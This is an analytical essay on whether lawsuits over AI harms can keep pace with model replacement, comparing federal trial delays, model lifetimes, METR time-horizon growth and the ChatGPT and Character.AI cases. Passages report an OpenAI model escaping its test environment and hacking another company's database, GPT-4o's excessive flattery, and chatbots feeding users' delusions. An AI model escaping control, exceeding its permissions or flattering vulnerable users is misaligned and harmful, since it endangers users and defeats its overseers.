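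For these reasons Weil wants legislatures, not courts, to write the rules for lawsuits over AI harms. He helped design a Rhode Island bill that would make a developer liable if its system did something that would be a tort if a human did it, provided that neither the user nor anyone who had modified the system intended or could have foreseen it. He warns against reading his case for liability as "an argument for judge-made law", because litigation may establish the new rules too slowly.

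### Whether lawsuits improve the law

Another argument for case law is that it improves with use. In 1977 the economist Paul Rubin and the legal scholar George Priest separately explained how the law could become more efficient, meaning better at keeping the combined cost of accidents and precautions low, even if judges weren't trying to make it so.

In Rubin's account, people who repeatedly face an inefficient rule keep challenging it until a court changes it, while people who face an efficient rule tend to settle. This process works best when both sides have a lasting interest in the rule. A chatbot developer has such an interest, but Daniel will probably sue only once. Rubin recognised that in such cases the law tends to shift in favour of the side with the lasting interest.

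In Priest's account, the law can improve without anyone litigating strategically, because inefficient rules produce costlier disputes, more of which go to court, and judges get more chances to replace those rules. Suppose judges decide by tossing a coin, and a bad rule comes before an appeals court ten times a year but a good rule only twice. The bad rule then lasts about ten weeks on average and the good one a year, so the good rule applies five-sixths of the time. If all of this happened fifty times more slowly, with the bad rule coming up once every five years, the good rule would still apply five-sixths of the time in the long run, but a bad rule would last ten years on average. Even if the theory is right about where the law ends up, change that slow is little help to the users of a model that its developer replaces within months.

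Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer studied a different mechanism in *The Evolution of Common Law* (2007): judges often avoid a precedent by finding a relevant difference between the old case and the new one. One court might rule that a warning label protects a chatbot developer, and a later court might make an exception for conversations that last weeks. In their model, judges do this partly to serve their own preferences. The law still improves on average because each distinction makes it more precise and the biases of different judges tend to cancel out.

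Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010), in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, tested whether courts converge on one answer. They studied the economic loss rule, which generally stops people from suing in tort over purely financial losses. If a builder's mistake makes a house expensive to repair but injures nobody, the owner usually has to rely on the contract. They examined 461 decisions by state appeals courts in construction disputes from 1970 to 2005. The law did not settle in that period, and it developed differently in different states. The claims that plaintiffs chose to bring influenced its direction.

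This result covers one rule in one industry, and it doesn't show that the law got worse. But it matters for AI because similar limits on suing over financial losses make it harder for a consumer defrauded by an AI sales agent to sue. Levmore (2019), in *Convergence and Then Downstream Divergence in Torts and Other Law*, argues that legal systems tend to agree on their starting points and then diverge in the details. Courts may all agree that chatbot developers must take reasonable care and still disagree about how often a safeguard should re-check a long conversation, which is what Daniel's developer needs to know.

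### Legislatures are slow too

Defenders of the courts can accept much of this and reply that legislation is no better. American agencies must analyse the effects of a new rule, invite comments and prepare for lawsuits, so they may take years to write one and then hesitate to change it. Dickinson's main example of a statute that aged badly is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to deal with hackers. A later amendment extended it to almost every computer on the internet, and some people read it to cover employees who checked private email at work against company policy. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021. But the example also counts against the courts, because federal appeals courts had disagreed about the question for years.

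A more recent example is Europe's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even the earlier date is more than six and a half years after the proposal. In the United States, as of early December 2026, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) counted three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. Most measures in one of them, the SAFE AI Act, would take another 18 months to start.

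Dickinson and Frazier suggest that any new AI law should expire unless lawmakers renew it, and should take effect only once officials can enforce it. They doubt that politicians will be this patient. But courts aren't faster just because legislatures are slow, and California and New York have passed frontier safety laws. A statute can also bind every developer in a state at once, which the verdict in Daniel's case cannot do.

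The two sides disagree about four questions that evidence could help to answer:

1. How long do courts take to settle a rule, compared with the time a model stays in use? Expected liability can influence a developer during the wait, but only if it can predict the outcome.
2. Do companies make their products safer when someone sues, or only after they lose? If they act early, the date of the judgment matters much less.
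3. Does a ruling about one model also apply to the next? Dickinson's argument depends on courts giving reasons general enough to outlast the product.
4. What share of harms ever reaches a court? Sharkey's regulators can't learn from a lawsuit that nobody files, and Weil's punitive damages can't charge for an accident that nobody traces to an AI system.

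## The lag in numbers: years to a precedent, months to a new model

The median civil case that reached trial in US federal courts in the year to June 2026 did so 33.7 months after the complaint, according to U.S. Courts' *Judicial Caseload Profile*. OpenAI offered its GPT-5.1 models in ChatGPT for about four months. Each figure covers only part of the time that matters, so the gap between them doesn't by itself prove the courts' critics right. The court figure leaves out the time before the complaint and after the trial begins, and the ChatGPT figure excludes the time businesses keep using a model after it has left ChatGPT.

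### What the court tables count

The median wait for a federal civil trial rose from 28.3 months in 2021 to 35.7 in 2023, and has fallen slightly each year since. A more detailed table, U.S. Courts' *Time Intervals from Filing Date to Beginning Date for Completed Civil Trials*, lists 1,495 trials for the year to September 2025, with a median of 34.8 months from the original filing to the start of trial. The median was 37.0 months for jury trials and 28.6 for trials before a judge alone. The table leaves out trials held by magistrate judges, who assist the district judges and can try a civil case if both sides agree.

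The wait also depends on where the plaintiff sues. In the Middle District of Florida, which decided the *Garcia* motion, the median jury trial began after 27.9 months. In the Northern District of California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, it began after 44.4 months.

Very few cases get that far. U.S. Courts' *Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases Terminated* counts cases that ended in the same year. Of 355,243 cases, 1,462 (about 0.4 percent) ended at the trial stage. Those cases took a median of 30.7 months from filing to end, less than the 34.8 months that the other table gives for merely reaching trial. The two tables cover different sets of cases (this one excludes prisoners' petitions, for example), so one median can't meaningfully be subtracted from the other.

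The 0.4 percent is also misleadingly low. One court, the Northern District of Florida, closed 148,428 of the cases, mostly from mass litigation over 3M's military earplugs, and only nine of its cases ended at trial. Without that district, the share is 0.7 percent. Large batches like this distort the median time for all civil cases too. It fell from 22.5 months in the year to June 2025 to 6.9 months the following year, but not because judges became three times faster.

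A developer hoping to learn from a verdict will usually not get one, and when a verdict does come, it takes about three years. Interim rulings arrive sooner. The court in *Garcia* ruled on the motion to dismiss seven months after the complaint.

### Before the complaint and after the verdict

Both tables start from the complaint, but Daniel's injury came earlier. Limitation periods, the deadlines for filing a suit, limit the delay between the two. In Florida he has two years to sue for negligence and four for a defective product. The product deadline runs from when he discovered, or should have discovered, the relevant facts, so a victim who is slow to suspect the chatbot may have longer. A family with a chat log and a lawyer can sue much sooner, within months.

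After the verdict, the losing side can ask the trial judge to overturn it or order a new trial, and then appeal. Suppose Daniel files six months after his fall and gets a jury trial 37 months later, the median wait. If the trial and the motions after it take six months and the appeal takes a year, the appeals court rules 61 months after the fall. That ruling would be one opinion from one court, and settling the rule would take more cases. Courts had not settled the limit on suing over financial losses after 35 years of appeals.

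### Four cases, from injury to ruling

Real technology cases vary much more than the medians suggest.

| Case | Harm | Suit | Ruling | Time from harm to ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | April 2019 | 2021 | Jury verdict, August 2025 | 6 years 3 months |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | May 2023 | June 2023 | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 | 2 years |
| *K.G.M. v. Meta* | From childhood | 2023 | Jury verdict, March 2026 | About 11 years from her first use of Instagram |
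| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | February 2024 | October 2024 | Motion to dismiss mostly denied, May 2025 | 15 months |

In *Benavides*, a Tesla Model S running the company's Autopilot driver-assistance software went through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. A federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible and awarded about $243 million against it. In February 2026, almost seven years after the crash, the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal, so a binding opinion could take even longer.

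*Walters* moved much faster. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued in Georgia about a month later, and a state judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The kind of harm explains much of the speed. The journalist saw the false statement immediately, knew which chatbot had produced it, and checked it, so nobody had to investigate the cause, as they would after a crash or an illness.

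The social media cases are at the other extreme. K.G.M., who was 20 at the time of her trial, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Her injury has no single date, and the apps changed repeatedly while she was growing up. New Mexico also won a verdict against Meta in March 2026, in a suit its attorney general had filed in December 2023. These were state cases, which the federal tables do not cover.

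A panel of federal judges grouped the social media lawsuits together in October 2022. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reported in May that the first trial was scheduled for June 15, 2026, more than three and a half years later. The group included thousands of claims by individuals and claims by dozens of state attorneys general. Trying a few test cases first saves the courts from repeating work, but the other cases have to wait.

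All four rulings came from trial courts, so none is binding precedent. In these examples, the ruling that came soonest after the injury was an interim decision that assumed the plaintiff's allegations were true. The slowest were verdicts from juries that had heard evidence about how the product worked. A developer that wants better information about a harm will generally have to wait longer for it.

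### How long a model stays in use

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists when the company withdrew several models from ChatGPT. The lifetimes below run from each model's release to its withdrawal.

| Model | Released in ChatGPT | Withdrawn from ChatGPT | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | February 2026 | 21 months |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | February 2026 | 10 months |
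| GPT-4.1 | May 2025 | February 2026 | 9 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | March 2026 | 4 months |

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 was available for about a year, from February 2025 to February 2026. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case, from ChatGPT ten months after Adam Raine's death, before any court had decided whether the model was to blame.

These dates make models look shorter-lived than they are. OpenAI kept the retired models available through its API, the service that lets other companies build on them. Some business and university customers also kept GPT-4o in their customised chatbots until April 2026. A clinic's AI medical assistant could therefore still run on a model the public could no longer choose in ChatGPT, and a ruling about that model could still protect the clinic's patients.

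Replacing a model doesn't necessarily remove its faults either. When OpenAI retired these models, it moved existing conversations to newer models. Someone in the middle of a conversation like Daniel's would have continued it with a different model, whose safeguard might have had the same weakness. The earlier formula, rⁿ, gives the chance that a weakness lasts until the ruling. If Daniel's ruling takes 61 months and each model lasts 21 months, the developer replaces its model about three times before the ruling. If the weakness has a 90 percent chance of surviving each replacement, there is a 73 percent chance that it is still there at the ruling. If each model lasts only four months, there are about 15 replacements, and the chance drops to 21 percent.

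### How fast capabilities grow

Counting replacements treats a minor update the same as a major advance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures something closer to the size of the advance, using a method explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent.

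A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR originally estimated in March 2025 that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it published new estimates based on more tasks. The doubling time was 131 days, or about 4.3 months, for models released since 2023, with an error range of 107 to 161 days. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of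 Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the update puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

If the horizon doubles every d months, then over m months it grows by a factor of

2^(m/d)

With m at 34.8 months, the median wait for a trial in the September 2025 table, the results are:

| Doubling time | Doublings before trial | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (original estimate) | 5.0 | 31 times |
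| 161 days (slow end of the range since 2023) | 6.6 | 96 times |
| 4.3 months (central estimate since 2023) | 8.1 | 270 times |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 update) | 9.7 | 810 times |
| 107 days (fast end of the range since 2023) | 9.9 | 960 times |
| 89 days (estimate since 2024) | 12.0 | 4,000 times |

Using the more recent median wait of 33.7 months would lower these results by roughly a tenth to a quarter. The doubling time matters far more, because a small error in it compounds over three years. Changing the doubling time from 4.3 months to 3.6 triples the results.

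Actual models provide a rough check. METR puts the horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 at 3.6 minutes. A lawsuit filed that month would have reached trial in about October 2026 if it took the median time. By then, according to Faisal's account of the November update, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon was about 670 times as long at trial as at filing.

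Even this check depends on the choice of tasks. With its earlier set, METR had put the same version of GPT-4 at 8.5 minutes, which would make the growth about 280-fold.

### Trouble measuring the newest models

The best models have become too good for the test. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using in May 2026. It had doubled the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more, to 31, but had timed people on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could already do most of it. The November update added longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of their human completion times are also estimates.

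In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR writes that in January she guessed the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By early March, Cotra thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizon of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling times changed by at most 10 percent, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias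 that the reanalysis did not test.

When METR changed its tasks in January, it re-tested only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Daniel's expert witness may have the same problem when trying to find out how his chatbot behaved after two hundred messages. The court can order the developer to hand over evidence, but the expert will then depend on what the developer has kept.

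### Why a longer horizon is not a measure of danger

A model with 270 times the time horizon is not 270 times as dangerous, and it isn't clear that it is 270 times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, but beyond that, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so some of the doublings since 2023 took little improvement in capability.

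METR's tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, which most work lacks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the author and investor Ramez Naam, compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. Naam finds that at an 80 percent success rate, the forecast task lengths are 33 times longer than those measured at OpenAI and 41 times longer than those at Google. Faisal reports that the measured lengths were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

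Horizon is even less closely linked to harm. A chatbot needs very little skill to agree that Daniel should stop taking his epilepsy tablets, and a model from 2023 could have done it. A newer model might be safer because it understands the risk better, or more dangerous because Daniel has learned to trust it. For a fault like this, whether the weak safeguard carried over to the next model matters more than how many times the horizon doubled in between.

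For other harms, the doublings do matter. The OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment in July 2026 and hacked another company's database needed abilities that the models of 2023 lacked. Nobody could have sued over such an attack by an AI model three years earlier, so courts have had little chance to develop rules for it. If the trend continues, most trials that begin in 2029 will concern models whose time horizons are a small fraction of those of the best models then in use. The rulings may be right about the older models but provide little guidance on what the newer ones can do.

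### Which delays the law requires

Legal deadlines account for little of the three-year wait. In an ordinary federal case, the plaintiff has 90 days to deliver the complaint to the defendant, who then has 21 days to respond. After the judgment, the parties have 28 days to ask for a new trial and 30 days to file a notice of appeal. Even if everyone uses every day allowed, these periods total less than six months. No federal statute sets a general deadline for a civil trial to begin. The Speedy Trial Act covers only criminal cases, so those cases tend to get courtrooms first.

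The same federal rules apply in every district, yet in the year to September 2025 the median wait for a civil trial was 15.6 months in eastern Virginia and 66.8 months in eastern California. Differences in the districts' cases are unlikely to explain a fourfold gap. Much of the wait must come from how many cases each judge has and how the court manages them. The national caseload profile for June 2026 shows 847 pending cases per federal judgeship and only 15 completed trials per judgeship over the year. Just over a quarter of pending civil cases were more than three years old.

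More judges might help, but the national figures give little reason to expect a quick improvement. The total time that judgeships stood vacant fell by two-thirds between 2021 and 2026, from 783 months a year to 262, yet the median wait for a civil trial grew by more than five months. The pandemic makes 2021 a poor baseline, though, and clearing old cases can raise the median because a case counts towards it only when it reaches trial.

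The parties cause some of the delay. OpenAI moved *Walters* from state court to federal court, where it spent part of 2023 before returning. In *Benavides*, Tesla said it could not find certain data from the crash, and an expert hired by the plaintiffs later recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding the data. A defendant that expects to lose can also save money by delaying the case, unless the court adds interest to the award.

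But plaintiffs also need time. Daniel's lawyers have to obtain the developer's test reports, find an expert who can interpret them, and question the engineers who wrote them. A court that allowed three months for this could reach a verdict while people were still using the same model, but the jury might never see the report that explains why the safeguard failed.

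## What companies change before any judgment

On August 26, 2025, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco over their son's death. The same day, the company admitted in a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on. OpenAI wrote that the chatbot might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Daniel's lawyers needed discovery to learn this about his chatbot, but engineers at every rival company could read OpenAI's admission 137 days after Adam's death, before a judge had done anything.

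If lawsuits often have this effect, the three-year wait for a trial matters much less. But a change that follows a lawsuit may have another cause. OpenAI was also facing bad press, questions from regulators and new state laws, and it regularly replaces its models anyway.

### The ChatGPT cases by date

| Date | Plaintiffs and courts | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | | Releases GPT-4o |
| April 11, 2025 | Adam Raine dies | |
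| Late April 2025 | | Withdraws an update that made GPT-4o too flattering |
| August 4, 2025 | | Adds reminders to take breaks |
| August 2025 | | Replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5, then restores it for paying users |
| August 26, 2025 | The Raines sue | Admits that safeguards weaken in long conversations |
| September 2025 | | Introduces parental controls |
| October 27, 2025 | | Reports safer answers to users in distress |
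| November 6, 2025 | Other plaintiffs file seven more suits | |
| November 14, 2025 | Those plaintiffs ask for one judge to handle all eight cases | |
| January 29, 2026 | | Announces GPT-4o's removal |
| January 30, 2026 | A judge hears the request | |
| February 3, 2026 | The judge coordinates 12 cases and pauses them | |
| February 13, 2026 | | Removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| August 4, 2026 | A new judge approves the plaintiffs' lead lawyers | |

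OpenAI made several of these changes before anyone sued. When the April update made GPT-4o absurdly flattering, users mocked it in public and the company withdrew the update within days. A former OpenAI safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour broke the company's own written guidelines for its models. On August 4, OpenAI conceded in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency. A few days later it tried to replace the model with GPT-5, which it said gave poor responses in mental health emergencies at least 25 percent less often. Users objected so strongly that it brought GPT-4o back. OpenAI had therefore already tried to switch to a safer model before the Raines filed their complaint.

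A week after the complaint, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a 120-day plan and promised parental controls within a month. OpenAI said the work was already under way. In its August 26 post, it had said that it planned to publish more after its next major update, but that recent cases had made it important to do so sooner. By its own account, these events sped up its actions more than they changed them.

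Other changes took longer. The August post raised the idea of a trusted contact whom the company could alert if an adult user seemed to be in danger. That feature began to reach users in May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The same month, OpenAI reported tests of "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT notice risks that build up over many messages. It was still working on this weakness nine months after admitting it, and called the problem a difficult, long-term challenge.

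OpenAI's October update, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), gives a better idea of what prompted the changes. Clinicians compared answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found 52 percent fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. In OpenAI's automated tests of deliberately hard cases, the share of acceptable answers rose between the August version of GPT-5 and the new one from 77 to 91 percent for suicide and self-harm, and from 27 to 92 percent for other mental health emergencies, such as psychosis.

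The Raine case was about suicide, but the larger improvement was in the other category. People who say ChatGPT made them delusional first sued on November 6, ten days after OpenAI published these results. Journalists had been reporting such delusions since the summer, so press coverage probably explains this part of the update better than litigation does. The lower starting score also left more room to improve. OpenAI added emotional reliance and these other emergencies to the standard safety tests for its future models, so the change should outlast GPT-5.

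### Why GPT-4o left ChatGPT

The plaintiffs' lawyers say their lawsuits forced OpenAI to retire GPT-4o. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026) called it "no coincidence" that the announcement came one day before the coordination hearing, and suggested that OpenAI wanted to limit its liability before going public. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), also presents the retirement as a response to the harms alleged in the suits. But the entry's summary is labeled as AI-generated, and the entry offers no evidence about how OpenAI made the decision.

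OpenAI (2026) gave different reasons for retiring GPT-4o in its announcement. It said that newer models now had the warmth and customisation options that GPT-4o's users wanted, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI retired several other models at about the same time, which fits a routine replacement. It also promised in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) to keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation".

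People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by To Vima, that officials wanted to drop GPT-4o partly because they found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. That reason was not in the announcement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said publicly in October that the model was harming some users.

The timing of the hearing is weak evidence for the lawyers' account. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI filed a brief in favour of coordinating the cases, while the Raines and another plaintiff opposed it. OpenAI had little reason to retreat from a hearing where it sought the same outcome as most of the plaintiffs. The judge then paused the cases until a coordination judge could take over and barred discovery motions in the meantime. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT ten days into that pause. Almost six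 months later, the new judge approved four co-lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

OpenAI's usage figure isn't strong evidence either. By January, only people paying at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. The company cited low usage after making the model hard to reach. Even 0.1 percent could have meant hundreds of thousands of people a day.

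A comparison with August 2025 is more informative. OpenAI gave in to its users then, but in February it went ahead with retiring GPT-4o even though more than 20,000 people had signed petitions, including one calling for Altman to retire. By then it had better replacements and fewer GPT-4o users to lose. It also faced at least a dozen lawsuits of a kind it had not faced in early August. A California law on companion chatbots had taken effect on January 1, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had raised the deaths with OpenAI while reviewing its corporate restructuring.

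The lawsuits probably made it more expensive for OpenAI to back out of retiring GPT-4o a second time. A jury deciding on punitive damages would not think well of a company that kept selling a model after its chief executive had said it was harming people. But OpenAI had already tried to retire GPT-4o before the first suit, so the litigation may better explain why the company stuck to its decision than why it wanted to retire the model.

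The link between a lawsuit and a company's changes is clearer in a smaller case. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her former partner's delusions about her and helped him harass her. The company said it was reviewing her complaint and had suspended the relevant accounts, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. That response was quick and specific, but it doesn't protect people whose stalkers use other accounts.

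The litigation has kept growing since OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states sued on October 14, so nine state courts are now due to consider many of the same claims (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). By December 1, the San Francisco proceeding included 33 suits (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). A month earlier, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law could hold the developer responsible.

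### Character.AI's ban on under-18s

Character.AI made a larger change. When the *Garcia* suit was filed in October 2024, it announced new restrictions for minors and pop-up messages directing users to a suicide hotline. On October 29, 2025, it said users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25. No jury had heard a case against it, though five months earlier the judge in *Garcia* had refused to dismiss most of the claims.

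The company attributed the ban to news reports and questions from regulators, and didn't mention the lawsuits. The Federal Trade Commission had ordered Character.AI, OpenAI and five other companies in September to explain how they protect children, and California's governor had signed the companion chatbot law on October 13. The day before the announcement, two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. But these pressures were connected to the lawsuits, because bereaved parents who had sued were also testifying before the Senate. A complaint can prompt a hearing or a bill that changes a company's behaviour faster than the court could.

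Neither company gave up much of its business. Character.AI said that under-18s made up less than 10 percent of its users. OpenAI backed down from removing GPT-4o in August 2025, when doing so would have upset many paying customers, and withdrew it later, once few people were using it. Pressure before a judgment may therefore work better on features that a company can drop without losing much business than on the ones that earn its money.

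### Documents and reputation

Lawsuits can influence a company before judgment by exposing its documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that preparing the first eight ChatGPT cases would require questioning at least 20 corporate employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and examining terabytes of records. This evidence may show which extra safeguards are feasible, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In a copyright case, a judge ordered OpenAI in January 2026 to hand over 20 million anonymised chat logs, according to the Raines' law firm, Edelson (2026).

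Disclosures on this scale had not yet happened when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. The Tech Justice Law Project said that its suits had "uncovered" what the company knew from the start about the model's dangers, but the Washington Post had already reported in July 2024 that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety testing. If documents influenced the decision to remove the model, it was probably because the company expected to have to produce them.

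A lawsuit also makes a company investigate itself. OpenAI's lawyers had to review Adam's entire chat history to answer the Raines' complaint, and they filed their response within three months. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company gave the court the transcripts under seal, though the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. In its defense, OpenAI counted the times ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help. An engineer could use the same transcripts to see what the model did the rest of the time.

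Damage to a company's reputation can come even sooner. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had not alerted the police about the killer's ChatGPT account. Altman apologised publicly the week before the victims' families sued. But companies improve their reputations mostly through changes that outsiders can see, such as a new control panel for parents, and few people can tell whether a safeguard still works after two hundred messages.

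### Insurance as a price on risk

An insurer could turn the threat of lawsuits into a yearly premium. In the earlier example of Learned Hand's test, Daniel's developer faced an expected loss of $500,000 without a $200,000 check on long conversations. If it faces that loss every year, a fair premium is the same amount, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. If the check halves the risk, the premium falls by $250,000, which more than pays for the check, and no court has to rule first. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2026), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, propose something similar for AI systems that give legal advice. Insurers would monitor each system and charge less to insure accurate ones, and users harmed by bad advice could claim compensation without a lawsuit.

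This works only if the insurer can tell whether the check halves the risk. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that it can, because of the record of cyber insurance. Insurers have sold policies against hacking for decades but have struggled to learn which precautions prevent losses, so they have done little to make their customers more secure. AI insurers would have fewer past claims to learn from, and the models would change between claims.

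The fear of lawsuits made the shortage of information worse. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that companies often put lawyers in charge of investigating a breach to keep the findings confidential. The lawyers may tell the technical experts not to write a report, which leaves the insurer, and sometimes the company's own security staff, without a full account of what went wrong. A chatbot developer could handle Daniel's fall the same way.

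Many insurers have tried to avoid the risk of covering AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from certain policies. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An exclusion leaves developers to pay for the harm themselves, which may make them more careful, but it doesn't help them decide which safeguards are worth buying.

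Some cover does exist. The same newspaper reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, although one of its sources put the figure much lower. Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, sells policies that pay out when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. That rewards a company for maintaining its system's performance, but it would not help with Daniel's chatbot, whose safeguard had always weakened in long conversations.

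### Whether a fix counts as a confession

A company that improves its product after an accident may worry that the victim's lawyer will tell the jury it knew how to make the product safe all along. Rule 407 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence is meant to remove that worry. It bars plaintiffs from using a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, a defect in the product or the need for a warning. If Daniel's developer starts re-checking long conversations a month after his fall, his lawyers can't present the new check as proof that the old design was defective. They can use it for other purposes, such as rebutting a claim by the developer that such a check was impossible.

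California, where the coordinated ChatGPT cases are pending, gives companies less protection. Its rule bars plaintiffs from using later fixes to prove negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's supreme court held that the rule does not cover strict product liability. The court thought a mass producer was unlikely to leave a product unsafe just to keep a fix from a jury, because that would invite many more lawsuits. The ChatGPT plaintiffs bring both kinds of claim, so the October 2025 update could be admissible for strict liability but not for negligence. OpenAI's behaviour supports the court's reasoning, since it announced its changes while the Raine case was pending in California.

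Even the federal rule protects a company only against people who were injured before the fix, so someone hurt in December can cite an improvement made in October. The rule also covers measures rather than statements, so it probably would not keep out OpenAI's admission that safeguards weaken in long conversations. The states that sued in October 2026 quote OpenAI's own admissions about an incident at the AI company Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's AI agents. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to make a fix without explaining why, although the explanation is what other developers could use.

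### What hospitals and police learn from being sued

Medicine has a much longer record of lawsuits than AI, and researchers have measured their effects. In *Defensive Medicine*, Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied the American military health system, where soldiers on active duty cannot sue over careless treatment in a military hospital but their relatives can. When a base hospital closed, soldiers moved to civilian hospitals, where they could sue. Frakes and Gruber used these moves to separate the effect of liability from other differences between patients. They estimated that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by 5 percent with no measurable harm to patients, which suggests that the threat of being sued changed what doctors did without making patients safer.

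Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) found a less discouraging result in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*. They compared five states that capped some malpractice damages in the mid-2000s with states that did not, and found that avoidable hospital complications gradually became more common after the caps. Both studies can be right. If a hospital responds to lawsuits with better hygiene or staffing, soldiers who can't sue benefit too, so comparing patients in the same hospital would miss the improvement. The AI equivalent is a safeguard that a developer adds for all its users because a few might sue.

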